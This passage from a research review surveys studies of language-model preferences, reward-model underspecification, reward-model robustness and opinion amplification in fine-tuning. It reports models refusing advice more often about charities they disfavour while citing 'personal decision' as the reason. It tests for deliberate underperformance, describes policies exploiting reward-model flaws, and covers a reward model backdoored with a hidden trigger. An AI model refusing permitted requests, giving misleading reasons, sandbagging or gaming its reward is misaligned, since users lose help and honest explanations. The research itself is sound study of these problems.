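With short answers, 41 of 60 comparisons were significant, up from 22 with longer answers, but the changes seem to have been smaller. On matters of taste, the gap between North and South varied by 1.34 places across contexts, compared with about 2 places for the longer answers. Both results make sense if short answers are less noisy, because smaller shifts then become detectable. Swapping the options left the choice unchanged in 87.7 per cent of cases without reasoning and 81.6 per cent with it.

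Trhlik and colleagues made the same comparison for the outcomes with Qwen3 30B, and the short answers depended less on context by every measure. The share of significant changes in rank fell from 29.4 to 18.8 per cent, and the median change in exchange rates from a factor of 2.33 to 1.36. They conclude that reasoning amplifies context effects but doesn't create them. This is plausible because a model that has already written half a Reddit post has much more context to follow than one that has only read the instruction. But the evidence comes from one model in each experiment.

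They also collected 22,500 longer texts in which the models didn't have to make a choice. Nine models wrote on 100 topics in the five contexts, and automatic classifiers scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The ranking of the models changed with context, but the scores hardly differed, with a median distance of 0.3 percentage points from a reference text. This is consistent with the other results, because an essay on physics gives a model few opportunities to show a preference.

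### From preferences to donation advice

A writing task can change whose voice a model uses. Advice is a better test in this respect because the model answers as itself. A user may also act on the advice. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured the preferences of five leading models among 72 possible donation recipients, then looked for those preferences in the models' advice and work. The models come from two developers, and the study identifies them only by letters. The researchers asked each question in a separate query, so no model could see its earlier answers.

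The researchers first measured preferences in two ways. In one, the model chose between recipients in all 2,556 possible pairs, five times each, and the researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In the other, the model ranked 36 of the recipients in a single answer. The two rankings agreed closely in all five models. The models could also rank the names alphabetically when asked, and that order was unrelated to their preferences, so they weren't simply using alphabetical order when asked what they preferred.

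The preferences then predicted some kinds of behaviour much better than others:

| Behaviour | Correlation with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Ranking 36 recipients directly | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to advise on a recipient | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in one, not significant in two |

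The correlation for pairwise advice is the highest and probably the least surprising, because asking which of two organisations a model prefers is very close to asking which one deserves a donation. A model could answer both questions using information in its training text about each organisation's reputation, without the preference causing the advice. Slama and colleagues say their results are correlational and don't establish a cause. They also note that the prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have allowed the models to rely on their own preferences.

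A stricter test is whether the advice still follows the model's preferences when the user has other priorities. In an August 2026 abstract, Slama and colleagues describe simulated users whose priorities either matched or conflicted with the model's preferences, and again report that all five models gave advice in line with their own preferences. The size of the effect when priorities conflict would be worth knowing, because an adviser who follows their own preferences regardless of the client's goals gives poor advice.

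The results on refusals are more informative, because refusing is a separate behaviour from naming a favourite. For most of the study, Slama and colleagues used prompts that made the model begin its answer as if it had already agreed. To measure refusals, they removed these prompts and counted the attempts needed to get a valid answer, up to 100. All five models needed more attempts when the question involved recipients they liked less. With two disliked recipients, the number rose by more than the two separate effects combined.

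The reasons for refusing also varied with how much the model preferred the recipient. In three of the models, the stated reason was that the choice was a personal decision in 51 to 61 per cent of refusals about the least-preferred quarter of recipients, and in 96 to 99 per cent of those about the most-preferred quarter. Claims that the model had to stay neutral fell from 27–30 per cent to 1–2 per cent. A user who received such a refusal would probably take it for a fixed policy and would have no way of knowing that the model might have answered about another charity.

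### Working for a cause

Slama and colleagues tested whether models work better for recipients they prefer. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and told the model in the prompt that a correct answer would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Model C answered 88.9 per cent of the questions correctly for the recipients it liked least and 89.5 per cent for those it liked most, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427.

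An effect this small can still produce a correlation of 0.64, because the correlation depends on the order of the recipients, not on the size of the differences between them. With thousands of questions per recipient, even tiny differences in accuracy can line up with the preferences. Model B showed a similar pattern. Model D did slightly worse for recipients it preferred, but this result was statistically significant only on a smaller set of questions, not on the larger one. Before collecting the data, Slama and colleagues decided that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence.

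Slama and colleagues then tried longer tasks in which the model could use tools: 53 general assistance problems from a benchmark called GAIA and 16 hacking challenges from another called Cybench. Each model did every task five times for each of its five favourite and five least favourite recipients, which makes 1,325 runs per group on GAIA and 400 on Cybench. They found no significant differences between the groups, but warn that they could have missed small ones. If a model solves 80 per cent of the tasks and the runs are independent, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 4 percentage points on GAIA and 8 on Cybench. It would almost certainly miss an effect as small as Model C's on BoolQ.

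*Value Leakage* (2026) reports that in an agentic task that led to a donation, how long the models kept trying depended on who would receive the money. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Slama and colleagues' result, since they recorded whether the model solved the task, not how long it kept trying. A model could give up sooner when the money would go to a cause it dislikes and still have nearly the same success rate, if the extra attempts rarely succeed.

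Slama and colleagues suggest two reasons why preferences had so little effect on accuracy. Training models to be helpful may suppress the preferences, in which case they could reappear in tasks where it is less clear what would help the user. Or the preferences may be shallow associations that produce consistent rankings and little else. A third, more basic reason may be that a model's view of the charities is relevant when a user asks for advice about them, but not when the question is whether a passage supports a yes or a no. In that case, the view can affect accuracy only if it distracts the model or reduces its effort. The models also did as little reasoning as their settings allowed, so the experiment provides little evidence about deliberate underperformance, which would probably require some planning.

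### Why two methods agreed here

Slama and colleagues' two methods agreed closely, whereas Hung's five formats gave very different results for the same models. One likely reason, as with Chetvergov and colleagues' ratings and choices, is that Slama and colleagues asked almost the same question in both methods. Their correlations also include preferences that the models share, but this can't fully explain the difference from Hung's results, because some of Hung's formats disagreed even when averaged over the models.

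The subject probably matters as well. Training data contains a lot about well-known organisations and much less about what it would mean for a language model to lose its memory or run as several copies, so models may have clear preferences about the first and not the second. Researchers could test whether subject or format explains the disagreement in Hung's data by using the donation recipients in the points game. If a model gave up points to help its favourites in roughly the order of its ranking, the subject would be the more likely explanation. If the correlation fell to near zero, as it did between Hung's forced choice and numerical points game, the format would be more likely.

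### General principles and choices in games

Answers are harder to compare when the first question is about general priorities and the second is about what to do in a particular situation, as in Gu and colleagues' study of principles and scenarios. Games with fixed payoffs make the comparison easier, since the researchers know exactly what each choice gives each player.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses three social dilemmas, games in which a player's own interest can conflict with the group's. In the control condition, the language models' answers to separate questions about preferences suggested more concern for other people and the environment than their choices in the games did. In the games, they favoured their own payoff more strongly than preference models fitted to those answers predicted.

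A model that says it cares about others but then makes a selfish move may care only superficially, or it may have misjudged the consequences of a generous move. The study therefore estimates a model's preferences and the quality of its decisions together. Estimates from one game generally predicted the model's choices in another at least as well as the assumption that it acted almost perfectly on the priorities in its instructions. So a model's choices in a similar task may predict its behavior better than a questionnaire does, at least when both tasks are games.

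Utilities that closely fit a model's questionnaire answers may still not predict its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted utilities to seven models' choices among religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and subject. The study then used the same rankings in behavioural experiments, and its subtitle describes the outcome as a "utility-behavior gap".

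## Reward models that agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere

A language model trained by RLHF gets its preferences partly from a reward model, which learned its scores from a limited set of human comparisons. Many different scoring rules can fit the same comparisons. This is called underspecification, where a training method reliably produces models that do well on data like the training data but differ in how well they do on other data.

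Suppose developers have 100 pairs of answers, and the better answer is also the longer one in 90 of them. Reward model L has learned only to give longer answers higher scores. Reward model Q has learned something about quality and ranks 90 per cent of pairs correctly, whichever answer is longer. Their accuracy is the same until the data change:

| Test pairs | Accuracy of L | Accuracy of Q |
|---|---|---|
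| Better answer is longer in 90 of 100 | 90% | 90% |
| Better answer is longer in 50 of 100 | 50% | 90% |
| Better answer is always shorter | 0% | 90% |

Comparing L and Q pair by pair would reveal the difference even on familiar data. L gets all ten pairs with a shorter better answer wrong, while Q gets one of those ten and nine of the other 90 wrong, so they disagree on 18 pairs out of 100. But a developer who has trained only L has nothing to compare it with. Collecting a million more pairs wouldn't reveal L's flaw either if the better answer were still longer in 90 per cent of them.

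A rule that captured quality perfectly would fit all 100 pairs, so training should select it over L. But real comparisons are noisy, so this offers little protection. Reward models often agree with only about 70 per cent of human choices, a level that many imperfect rules could reach.

### Twenty-five reward models

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested an idea from general machine learning, underspecification, on reward models. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. The five runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined both the starting weights and the sample of text the model saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, again changing only the seed, which produced 25 reward models per size and task.

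The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4 per cent on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2 per cent on helpful replies, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

They agreed much less when picking the best of several new answers. With 16 summaries to choose from, two of the largest reward models picked the same one 57 per cent of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40 per cent of the time if they didn't, compared with 6 per cent by chance. Different picks may be harmless if the top few summaries are equally good, so the scores are more informative. Picking the best of 64 summaries raised the average score by 2.21 points when scored by the reward model that picked them, 1.96 when scored by others from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when scored by those from different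 runs.

So the improvement was still about three-quarters as large when scored by reward models from other runs. Some shortfall is unavoidable, because the summary that a reward model scores highest out of 64 is likely to be one it overrates. The proportion was also about three-quarters when there were only two summaries to choose from. Choosing from more candidates therefore widened the gap in points but showed no sign of making the reward models agree less.

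### How training widens the disagreement

RLHF changes the language model that writes the answers, whereas picking the best of several answers does not. Each new batch of answers in RLHF therefore comes from a policy (the language model in training) that already tends to write what its reward model scores highly. If that reward model is L, the policy will soon write answers longer than any in the comparisons. The human choices contain no information about whether extra length is still an improvement at that point, but L keeps rewarding it.

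Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The correlation between the rankings fell during training, and it fell furthest when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak. It was also lower for reward models from different pretraining runs than for those from the same run.

One remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. The Bradley-Terry loss stays the same if all of a model's scores for a prompt shift by the same amount. Such shifts would make the median of five models' scores meaningless, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that keeps the scores for each pair centered near zero.

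The table below gives their results for helpful replies with the smallest reward models, which have 220 million parameters. Each ensemble averages the scores of five of these models. A much larger reward model scored the finished policies, and higher scores are better.

| Strength of the drift penalty | One reward model | Five from one pretraining run | Five from different runs |
|---|---|---|---|
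| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The choice of reward model hardly matters when the penalty is strong, because the policy stays close to familiar answers. With a weak penalty, the policy trained on a single reward model ends up worse than if training had barely changed it. The policy trained on the ensemble from different pretraining runs also gets worse in the last row, but by far less.

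Larger reward models also helped. A policy trained with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model still scored 2.32 at the weakest penalty in the table. But these scores may be too high, because the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models and could make the same mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those comparisons, as the judge, they found more cases of policies getting worse as they drifted.

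Ensembles whose members are pretrained separately work better but cost more. Developers can afford five pretraining runs for models with 3 billion parameters, but few would pay for five runs of a leading model. Fine-tuning one pretrained model five times is much cheaper, but it gave much less protection where protection was most needed.

### Mistakes that the whole ensemble shares

An ensemble of five copies of L would be unanimous and would still score 0 per cent when the better answer is shorter. Eisenstein and colleagues found real examples of shared mistakes, even among reward models from different pretraining runs:

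- Policies trained for helpfulness began to write lists. The share of replies containing one rose to about half for the ensemble and for three of its five members, compared with about 8 per cent of the replies in the human comparisons.
- Policies trained to summarise Reddit posts wrote summaries about twice as long, and the longest passage they copied from the post also doubled.
- Policies trained to keep news summaries factual wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

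The longer summaries exaggerate people's slight preference for length. But lists were about equally common among the replies people chose and the ones they rejected, so the reward models' preference for lists probably came from something else the models had in common, such as the kind of text they were pretrained on.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles are good at showing uncertainty about close calls but not about answers far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way. Agreement between reward models is therefore weakest as evidence that their scores are right for the kinds of answers RLHF pushes the policy to produce.

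### Rankings that change with the wording

T5 is old and small by current standards, and later reward models are much more accurate on standard tests. The best exceed 95 per cent on RewardBench, a widely used collection of answer pairs. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this accuracy ten leading reward models keep when the pairs are altered but the better answer stays the same. The 28 types of alteration include paraphrases, typing errors, layout changes and irrelevant or misleading additions.

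The maths questions contain a natural version of the length example. The correct solutions all gave their final answers in one format and the incorrect solutions in another, so a reward model could get full marks using the format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model fell from 95 to 73 per cent. Its ranking must have changed in at least a fifth of the pairs, though a model that relied on format alone would have fallen to zero. A 20-billion-parameter InternLM reward model was unaffected.

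Paraphrasing lowered the same Skywork model's accuracy from 91 to 75 per cent and InternLM's from 88 to 80. Random typing errors usually lowered accuracy less, which is surprising if the problem is simply unfamiliar text. Perhaps paraphrasing removes differences in style that the reward models had relied on. It may also have changed some answers in ways that matter, since another language model wrote the paraphrases and Wu and colleagues checked them by hand only on a small scale. Deliberately misleading additions to computer code caused the largest drops, taking several models far below chance.

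The alterations also changed how the reward models ranked by accuracy. Among the seven that give each answer a numerical score, the most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 alterations. A developer who chose a reward model by its RewardBench score might therefore not get the best one for less familiar text.

### Training for consistency

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase:

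loss = (score − human rating)² + α × (score − score of paraphrase)²

They set α to 10, so a one-point gap between an answer and its paraphrase costs ten times as much as missing the human rating by one point. The model will therefore give up some accuracy for consistency. The table compares it with a reward model trained in the standard way:

| Type of question | Original pairs, standard | Original pairs, consistent | Altered pairs, standard | Altered pairs, consistent |
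|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the method roughly halved the drop in accuracy on difficult chat, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But slightly more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. The drop also shrank on safety questions, even though the new model was less accurate on both the original and the altered pairs. A smaller drop alone doesn't show that a reward model has improved, since a model that gave every answer the same score would have no drop.

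Defenders of the method can reply that some of the accuracy on the original pairs was never real, because it depended on quirks such as the format of maths answers. On that view, the altered pairs are the better test, and the method improved results in three of the four categories. It also helped with alterations very different from the paraphrases used in training, which suggests the model learned more than how to handle paraphrases. Adding the paraphrases to the training data without the consistency term reduced the drops in accuracy by less.

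There is modest evidence that a more consistent reward model leads to a better policy. When the two reward models each selected the best of 64 answers, or answers for further fine-tuning, a judge preferred those from the consistent model in up to 59 per cent of cases. Among answers of nearly equal length, the figures were 58 and 57 per cent for best-of-64 selection and 52 per cent for fine-tuning. Each test had only 100 to 250 pairs, so the fine-tuning result can't be distinguished from chance. The judge, Llama 3 70B, had also written the paraphrases, so the consistent reward model may have learned some of the judge's preferences.

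### Looking inside the reward model

Developers cannot always retrain a reward model, for instance when they are using someone else's. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tries to use the model's internal activity to find and correct unstable rankings. It calls a reward model unstable on a pair of answers if the model ranks them correctly but some change that keeps their meaning reverses the ranking.

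The study uses three kinds of change. It rewords some pairs, with a language model revising the wording up to 15 times until the ranking flips. Other pairs get remarks that praise the worse answer and criticise the better one. The third change is a hidden trigger in the prompt. It affects only a reward model that other researchers had deliberately compromised during training so that the trigger reverses its rankings.

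In a newer Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, rewording reversed 41 per cent of the initially correct rankings on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. This is close to a worst case, because the procedure searches for wording that reverses the ranking. Ordinary rewordings would presumably reverse far fewer.

To see what changes inside the reward model, the study uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the model's activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small classifier then uses the differences between the two answers' features to predict whether the pair has been altered. For the Skywork model's reworded pairs, it was right 94.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50.9 per cent for the same kind of classifier using the raw activity.

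These tests compare altered pairs whose ranking flipped with unaltered pairs, so a classifier could do well by recognising text that GPT-4o had rewritten, without detecting instability. There are signs of this in the study's follow-up, where accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent when Claude wrote the rewordings. Rewordings that leave the ranking unchanged would be a useful control.

Even 94.6 per cent accuracy may be too low in practice. If one pair in 100 had flipped, and the classifier had the same error rate on flipped and unflipped pairs, only about 15 per cent of the pairs it flagged would have flipped.

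The study also tests two repairs. Feature steering suppresses the 200 features whose activity rises most when pairs are altered. Residual correction trains a small add-on that adjusts the score, with a penalty for adjusting the scores of unaltered pairs. The table shows the share of flipped rankings that each repair restored on the harmlessness comparisons:

| Change | Reward model | Feature steering | Residual correction |
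|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Skywork 8B | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Added remarks | Skywork 8B | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Hidden trigger | Compromised model | 95.1% | 21.3% |

Neither method helped much with rewording, the change most likely to occur by accident. In a control experiment on the compromised model, suppressing 200 features chosen at random restored 34.8 per cent of the rankings that rewording had flipped, almost the same as the 35.4 per cent restored by suppressing the selected features. For rankings flipped by the hidden trigger, the figures were 14.1 per cent for the random features and 95.1 per cent for the selected ones. So the method seems to have found the features behind the trigger, but not those behind sensitivity to wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* suggests that rewording affects features that are entangled with the meaning of the answer.

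The repairs also differ in their side effects. After the repair for rewordings, the Skywork model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, stayed at about 87 per cent with residual correction but fell to 81 with steering. The study hasn't yet used a repaired reward model to train a policy, so it is unknown whether either method would make a language model's preferences more stable.

### Training without a separate reward model

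DPO has the same problems even though it trains the language model directly on the comparisons, because the comparisons are just as underspecified. If the better answer is longer in 90 of 100 pairs, DPO can fit most of them by making long answers more probable.

A model trained with DPO also contains an implicit reward model, whose reward for an answer is the term β × log(P / P_ref) from the DPO loss. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared such implicit reward models with ordinary reward models trained on the same data. The two were about equally accurate on familiar data, where the ordinary model was ahead in 52 per cent of experiments. On data from other sources, the ordinary model was ahead in more than 90 per cent. But its average lead in accuracy across five kinds of distribution shift was only 3 percentage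 points, and its largest was 7.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each type calculates its reward. An ordinary reward model scores its internal representation of the whole answer. If two answers have similar representations because they mean the same thing, raising the score of one tends to raise the score of the other. An implicit reward depends on the probability of the exact words. Suppose the reference copy gives two wordings of the same good advice a probability of 0.2 each, and DPO raises one to 0.4 while the other falls to 0.15. With β at 0.1, their rewards are +0.07 and −0.03. The second wording now has a lower reward than before training, although DPO raised the reward for the same advice in the first wording.

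In experiments with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, implicit reward models usually did worse than ordinary ones when the answers were paraphrased or translated. When the subject changed to maths or code, they did as well or better. DPO is therefore more sensitive to changes in wording, but not to every kind of unfamiliar data.

Razin and colleagues also tested the rival explanation that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained implicit and ordinary reward models to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models recognised them with 99.3 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the ordinary ones, even though they could not produce a single correct route.

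DPO avoids one part of the process that makes reward models disagree. In its basic form it learns from a fixed set of answers, so the policy can't keep moving towards new answers that a reward model scores too highly. But many developers now use DPO in rounds, with a reward model ranking the policy's latest answers to create the next set of comparisons, which brings back the feedback loop. When Lin and colleagues ran two such rounds on a 2-billion-parameter model, its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1 to 13.9 per cent with an ordinary reward model, but only to 11.1 per cent with DPO's implicit one.

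## Models trained on opinions mixed in known proportions

Many scoring rules can fit the same comparisons, and developers usually don't know how strongly their data favour one opinion. Liu and colleagues controlled the balance of opinion by mixing survey answers from two groups of Americans in proportions they chose. They then trained models on these answers and measured how closely the models' own answers matched the mixture.

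The questions come from OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys between 2017 and 2021. Liu and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only questions where the two groups' most common answers were on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for the party comparison, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

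Liu and colleagues used half of the questions for training and call these covered. They call the other half uncovered. Each covered question appears in 25 rewordings, so the party corpus has 2,500 examples. In a corpus that is 30 per cent Democratic, 30 per cent of the examples favour the Democrats' most common answer and the rest favour the Republicans'. The Democratic share runs from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, which makes eleven mixtures.

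Three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, each went through five training paths:

- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

Every path begins with SFT because the models first have to learn to answer with an option's number. In the main experiment, all stages before the last use an even mixture, so only the last stage pushes the model towards one group. In SFT, the mixture sets how often the model is trained to imitate each group's answer. In DPO, it sets how often each group's answer is labelled as the better one. In GRPO, the model samples eight answers to a prompt, and a random draw weighted by the mixture determines which group's answer earns the reward.

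### Agreement and amplification

The agreement score measures which group the model sides with. (It is unrelated to the agreement rate, which compares repeated trials.)

agreement score = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

The score uses only the model's most probable answer to each question and ignores answers that match neither group. After SFT on a corpus that was 60 per cent Democratic, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72. It had moved further from an even split than the corpus, which Liu and colleagues call amplification:

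amplification = agreement score − mixture, if the mixture is above 0.5

amplification = mixture − agreement score, if the mixture is below 0.5

Llama's amplification was therefore 0.12. The table averages this score over the eight mixtures from 10 to 90 per cent (leaving out 50), the three models and the three pairs of groups. The highest possible average is 0.25.

| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
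|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| SFT, DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |

On covered questions, amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of path, model and pair of groups. Liu and colleagues conclude that the path matters more than the model, but the model can also matter a lot. After SFT and GRPO, average amplification was 0.02 for Qwen and 0.13 for OLMo.

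The models learned something about the uncovered questions, even though their scores on them were negative. A model that ignored the mixture and always stayed at 0.5 would score −0.25. A score of −0.05 means that the models moved an average of 0.20 from 0.5 towards the favoured group, while the mixture itself was 0.25 from 0.5. Most of this movement came between mixtures of 30 and 70 per cent, and more one-sided data added little.

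The movement was smallest for education, where the scores ranged from −0.09 to −0.22. Perhaps people's views on one political question are more closely related to their party than to their schooling, which would make party opinions easier to extend to new questions.

### How a small majority becomes a near-certainty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace one kind of amplification to the penalty that RLHF and DPO give a model for drifting from the reference copy. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the drift.

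Suppose a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is then higher by log(p / (1 − p)). Moving a little probability from B to A earns that difference in reward, but it also increases the penalty. At the optimum, the gain and the cost are equal:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log odds of A − log reference odds of A)

Solving for the odds of A gives:

odds of A = reference odds of A × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

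With even reference odds, this is the same sharpening as in the earlier example of a 70 per cent majority. At p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, odds of 1.5 to 1 among raters become about 58 to 1 in the model. Slocum and colleagues say that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows the probability of A when 60 per cent of raters prefer it:

| Reference odds of A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
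|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 1 to 10 | 13% | 85% | 99.7% |
| 1 to 100 | 1.5% | 37% | 97% |

The middle column shows how one learned reward can produce different choices on different prompts. Suppose the reference copy is equally likely to choose A or B in a bare question but 100 times as likely to choose B in a news article. After training with β = 0.1, the model picks A 98 per cent of the time in the bare question and 37 per cent in the article, even though the reward for A is the same in both. A smaller β would make the choice more consistent across the two prompts, but also more extreme.

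Whether amplification is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If 60 per cent of them recognise the correct answer to a factual question, a model that gives it 98 per cent of the time is better than one that copies their errors. Slocum and colleagues mention a widely used set of comparisons in which raters disagree 37 per cent of the time, probably often by mistake. But on a political question, the same training would produce a model that almost never expresses the view of a 40 per cent minority.

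Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, with a new coefficient, α, for how varied the answers should be, while β controls the pull of the reference copy. The optimum becomes:

odds of A = (reference odds of A)^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a model trained on the 60 per cent majority for A gives A 60 per cent of the time if the reference model's odds of giving A were even, and 49 per cent of the time if they were 1 to 100. In their experiments with 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, raising α made the answers more varied, but setting it too high lowered their quality.

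### Comparing the formula with real DPO runs

Liu and colleagues used DPO with β = 0.1. For a corpus with a 60 per cent majority, the formula predicts that a model that treated all 25 rewordings as one question would give the majority answer about 98 per cent of the time and have an agreement score of 1. Llama's actual agreement score on party was 0.75.

Part of the shortfall may be due to chance. If the examples in a 60 per cent Democratic corpus were assigned to the two groups at random, about 15 per cent of questions would still have more Republican than Democratic examples. DPO would amplify the Republican answer on those questions. The run may also have stopped well before the optimum.

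Chance could also explain why models were so confident in their answers after DPO on an even mixture. Liu and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (complete certainty), and it was about 0.7 after SFT and DPO but below 0.25 after SFT alone. An exactly even split leaves the reference model's odds of choosing A over B unchanged, but 15 examples for A and 10 for B multiply them by 58. If examples were assigned at random, about 42 per cent of questions would have a split at least that uneven.

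*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), which also trained models on groups' survey answers, likewise found a stronger effect from DPO than from SFT. The gap between the rates it reported for a model's own group and for the other group was 0.127 after DPO and 0.074 after SFT.

### Amplification after supervised fine-tuning

The formula can't explain amplification after SFT, which has no reward, no reference copy and no β. If 60 per cent of the examples give answer A, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. A model that minimised this loss would therefore copy the mixture, but average amplification after SFT was 0.15.

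The most likely reason is that the agreement score counts only the most probable answer. If 60 per cent of the training answers to every question were Democratic, a model that copied the mixture perfectly would give the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 each time. Its agreement score would be 1, which is the maximum amplification, even though 40 per cent of its sampled answers would be Republican.

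Liu and colleagues considered and rejected this explanation. When they calculated a second score from the full probabilities, amplification shrank, most of all after SFT, but didn't disappear. However, the second score can have the same problem. It compares the model's distance from each group's real survey answers, and on many questions those answers are similar. If 60 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans choose A, a model that gives A a probability of 0.6 matches the Democrats exactly and scores 1 on that question, even if its corpus was only 60 per cent Democratic.

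A more direct test would be to sample many answers per question and compare how often the model chooses each opinion with that opinion's share of the training mixture. In practice, an application that always takes the most probable answer will show the full amplification, while one that samples at temperature 1 may show little of it after SFT.

### The effect of reasoning

Liu and colleagues also trained and tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote 60 to 120 words of reasoning in support of whichever answer the mixture assigned. In GRPO, the model being trained wrote its own reasoning. On covered questions, the agreement scores followed the mixture closely, though they were slightly less one-sided than the data after training paths that ended in DPO. On uncovered questions, the mixture had less effect than it did without reasoning.

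Yet these models were almost certain of their answers at every mixture. This may be because their uncertainty is about which side to argue. Once a model has written a paragraph in favour of stricter rules, for example, its answer is settled. Small differences between questions may decide which argument it begins, so the answers could split across questions in roughly the proportions of the data. These models had learned from written arguments for both sides, so the result doesn't show that asking an ordinary model to reason would reduce its amplification.

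### Which training can undo a preference

Liu and colleagues then used SFT to train eleven copies of each model, one on each of the eleven party mixtures. For Llama, this produced agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each copy further, looking for a final mixture that would bring its score back to 0.5.

A second round of SFT always worked. For all eleven copies of each of the three models, the score crossed 0.5 at a final mixture between 40 and 60 per cent. We would expect this from the loss, because the ideal SFT solution depends on the new data and not on where the model started.

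DPO on an even mixture left the copies close to their initial preferences. The formula also predicts this, since at p = 0.5 it multiplies the reference odds by one. To cancel reference odds of 1,000 to 1 at β = 0.1, the data must favour the opposing answer by 1,000^0.1, or about 2 to 1. The Llama copy trained only on Republican answers became neutral when 70 per cent of the DPO examples were Democratic. According to the formula, that mixture would cancel odds of about 4,800 to 1, which is plausible for a model trained on only one side's answers.

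The same copy stayed Republican after GRPO at every mixture, even when only Democratic answers earned a reward. If the model gives a Democratic answer once in 1,000 samples, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight answers will contain one. The other groups provide no training signal, because all their answers earn the same reward.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the share of such wasted groups. If each sample succeeds with probability q, it is:

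share of wasted groups = q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

The predicted share is under 1 per cent at q = 0.5, 43 per cent at 0.9 and 92 per cent at 0.99. In a controlled training run, the measured share matched the formula almost exactly and rose as the model improved.

Wasted groups probably also explain why GRPO amplified so little after DPO. Liu and colleagues set GRPO's KL penalty to zero, so the formula for the optimum doesn't apply, and the best strategy was to give the majority answer every time. But DPO had already made the model confident in one answer to each question, which left few groups with both answers to learn from. The low amplification score on this path may therefore mean that the model learned little from the last corpus, rather than that it learned the proportions accurately.

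Preferences were hardest to remove on training paths that used both DPO and GRPO. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama copies, 5 of the Qwen copies and 8 of the OLMo copies could not return to 0.5 with any final mixture. When DPO came last, the same was true of 3 Llama copies, 7 Qwen copies and no OLMo copies. With DPO or GRPO alone after SFT, at most two copies of each model could not return to 0.5. A developer who chose DPO followed by GRPO for its low amplification could end up with a model whose existing preference is very hard to correct.

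### Opinions or option numbers

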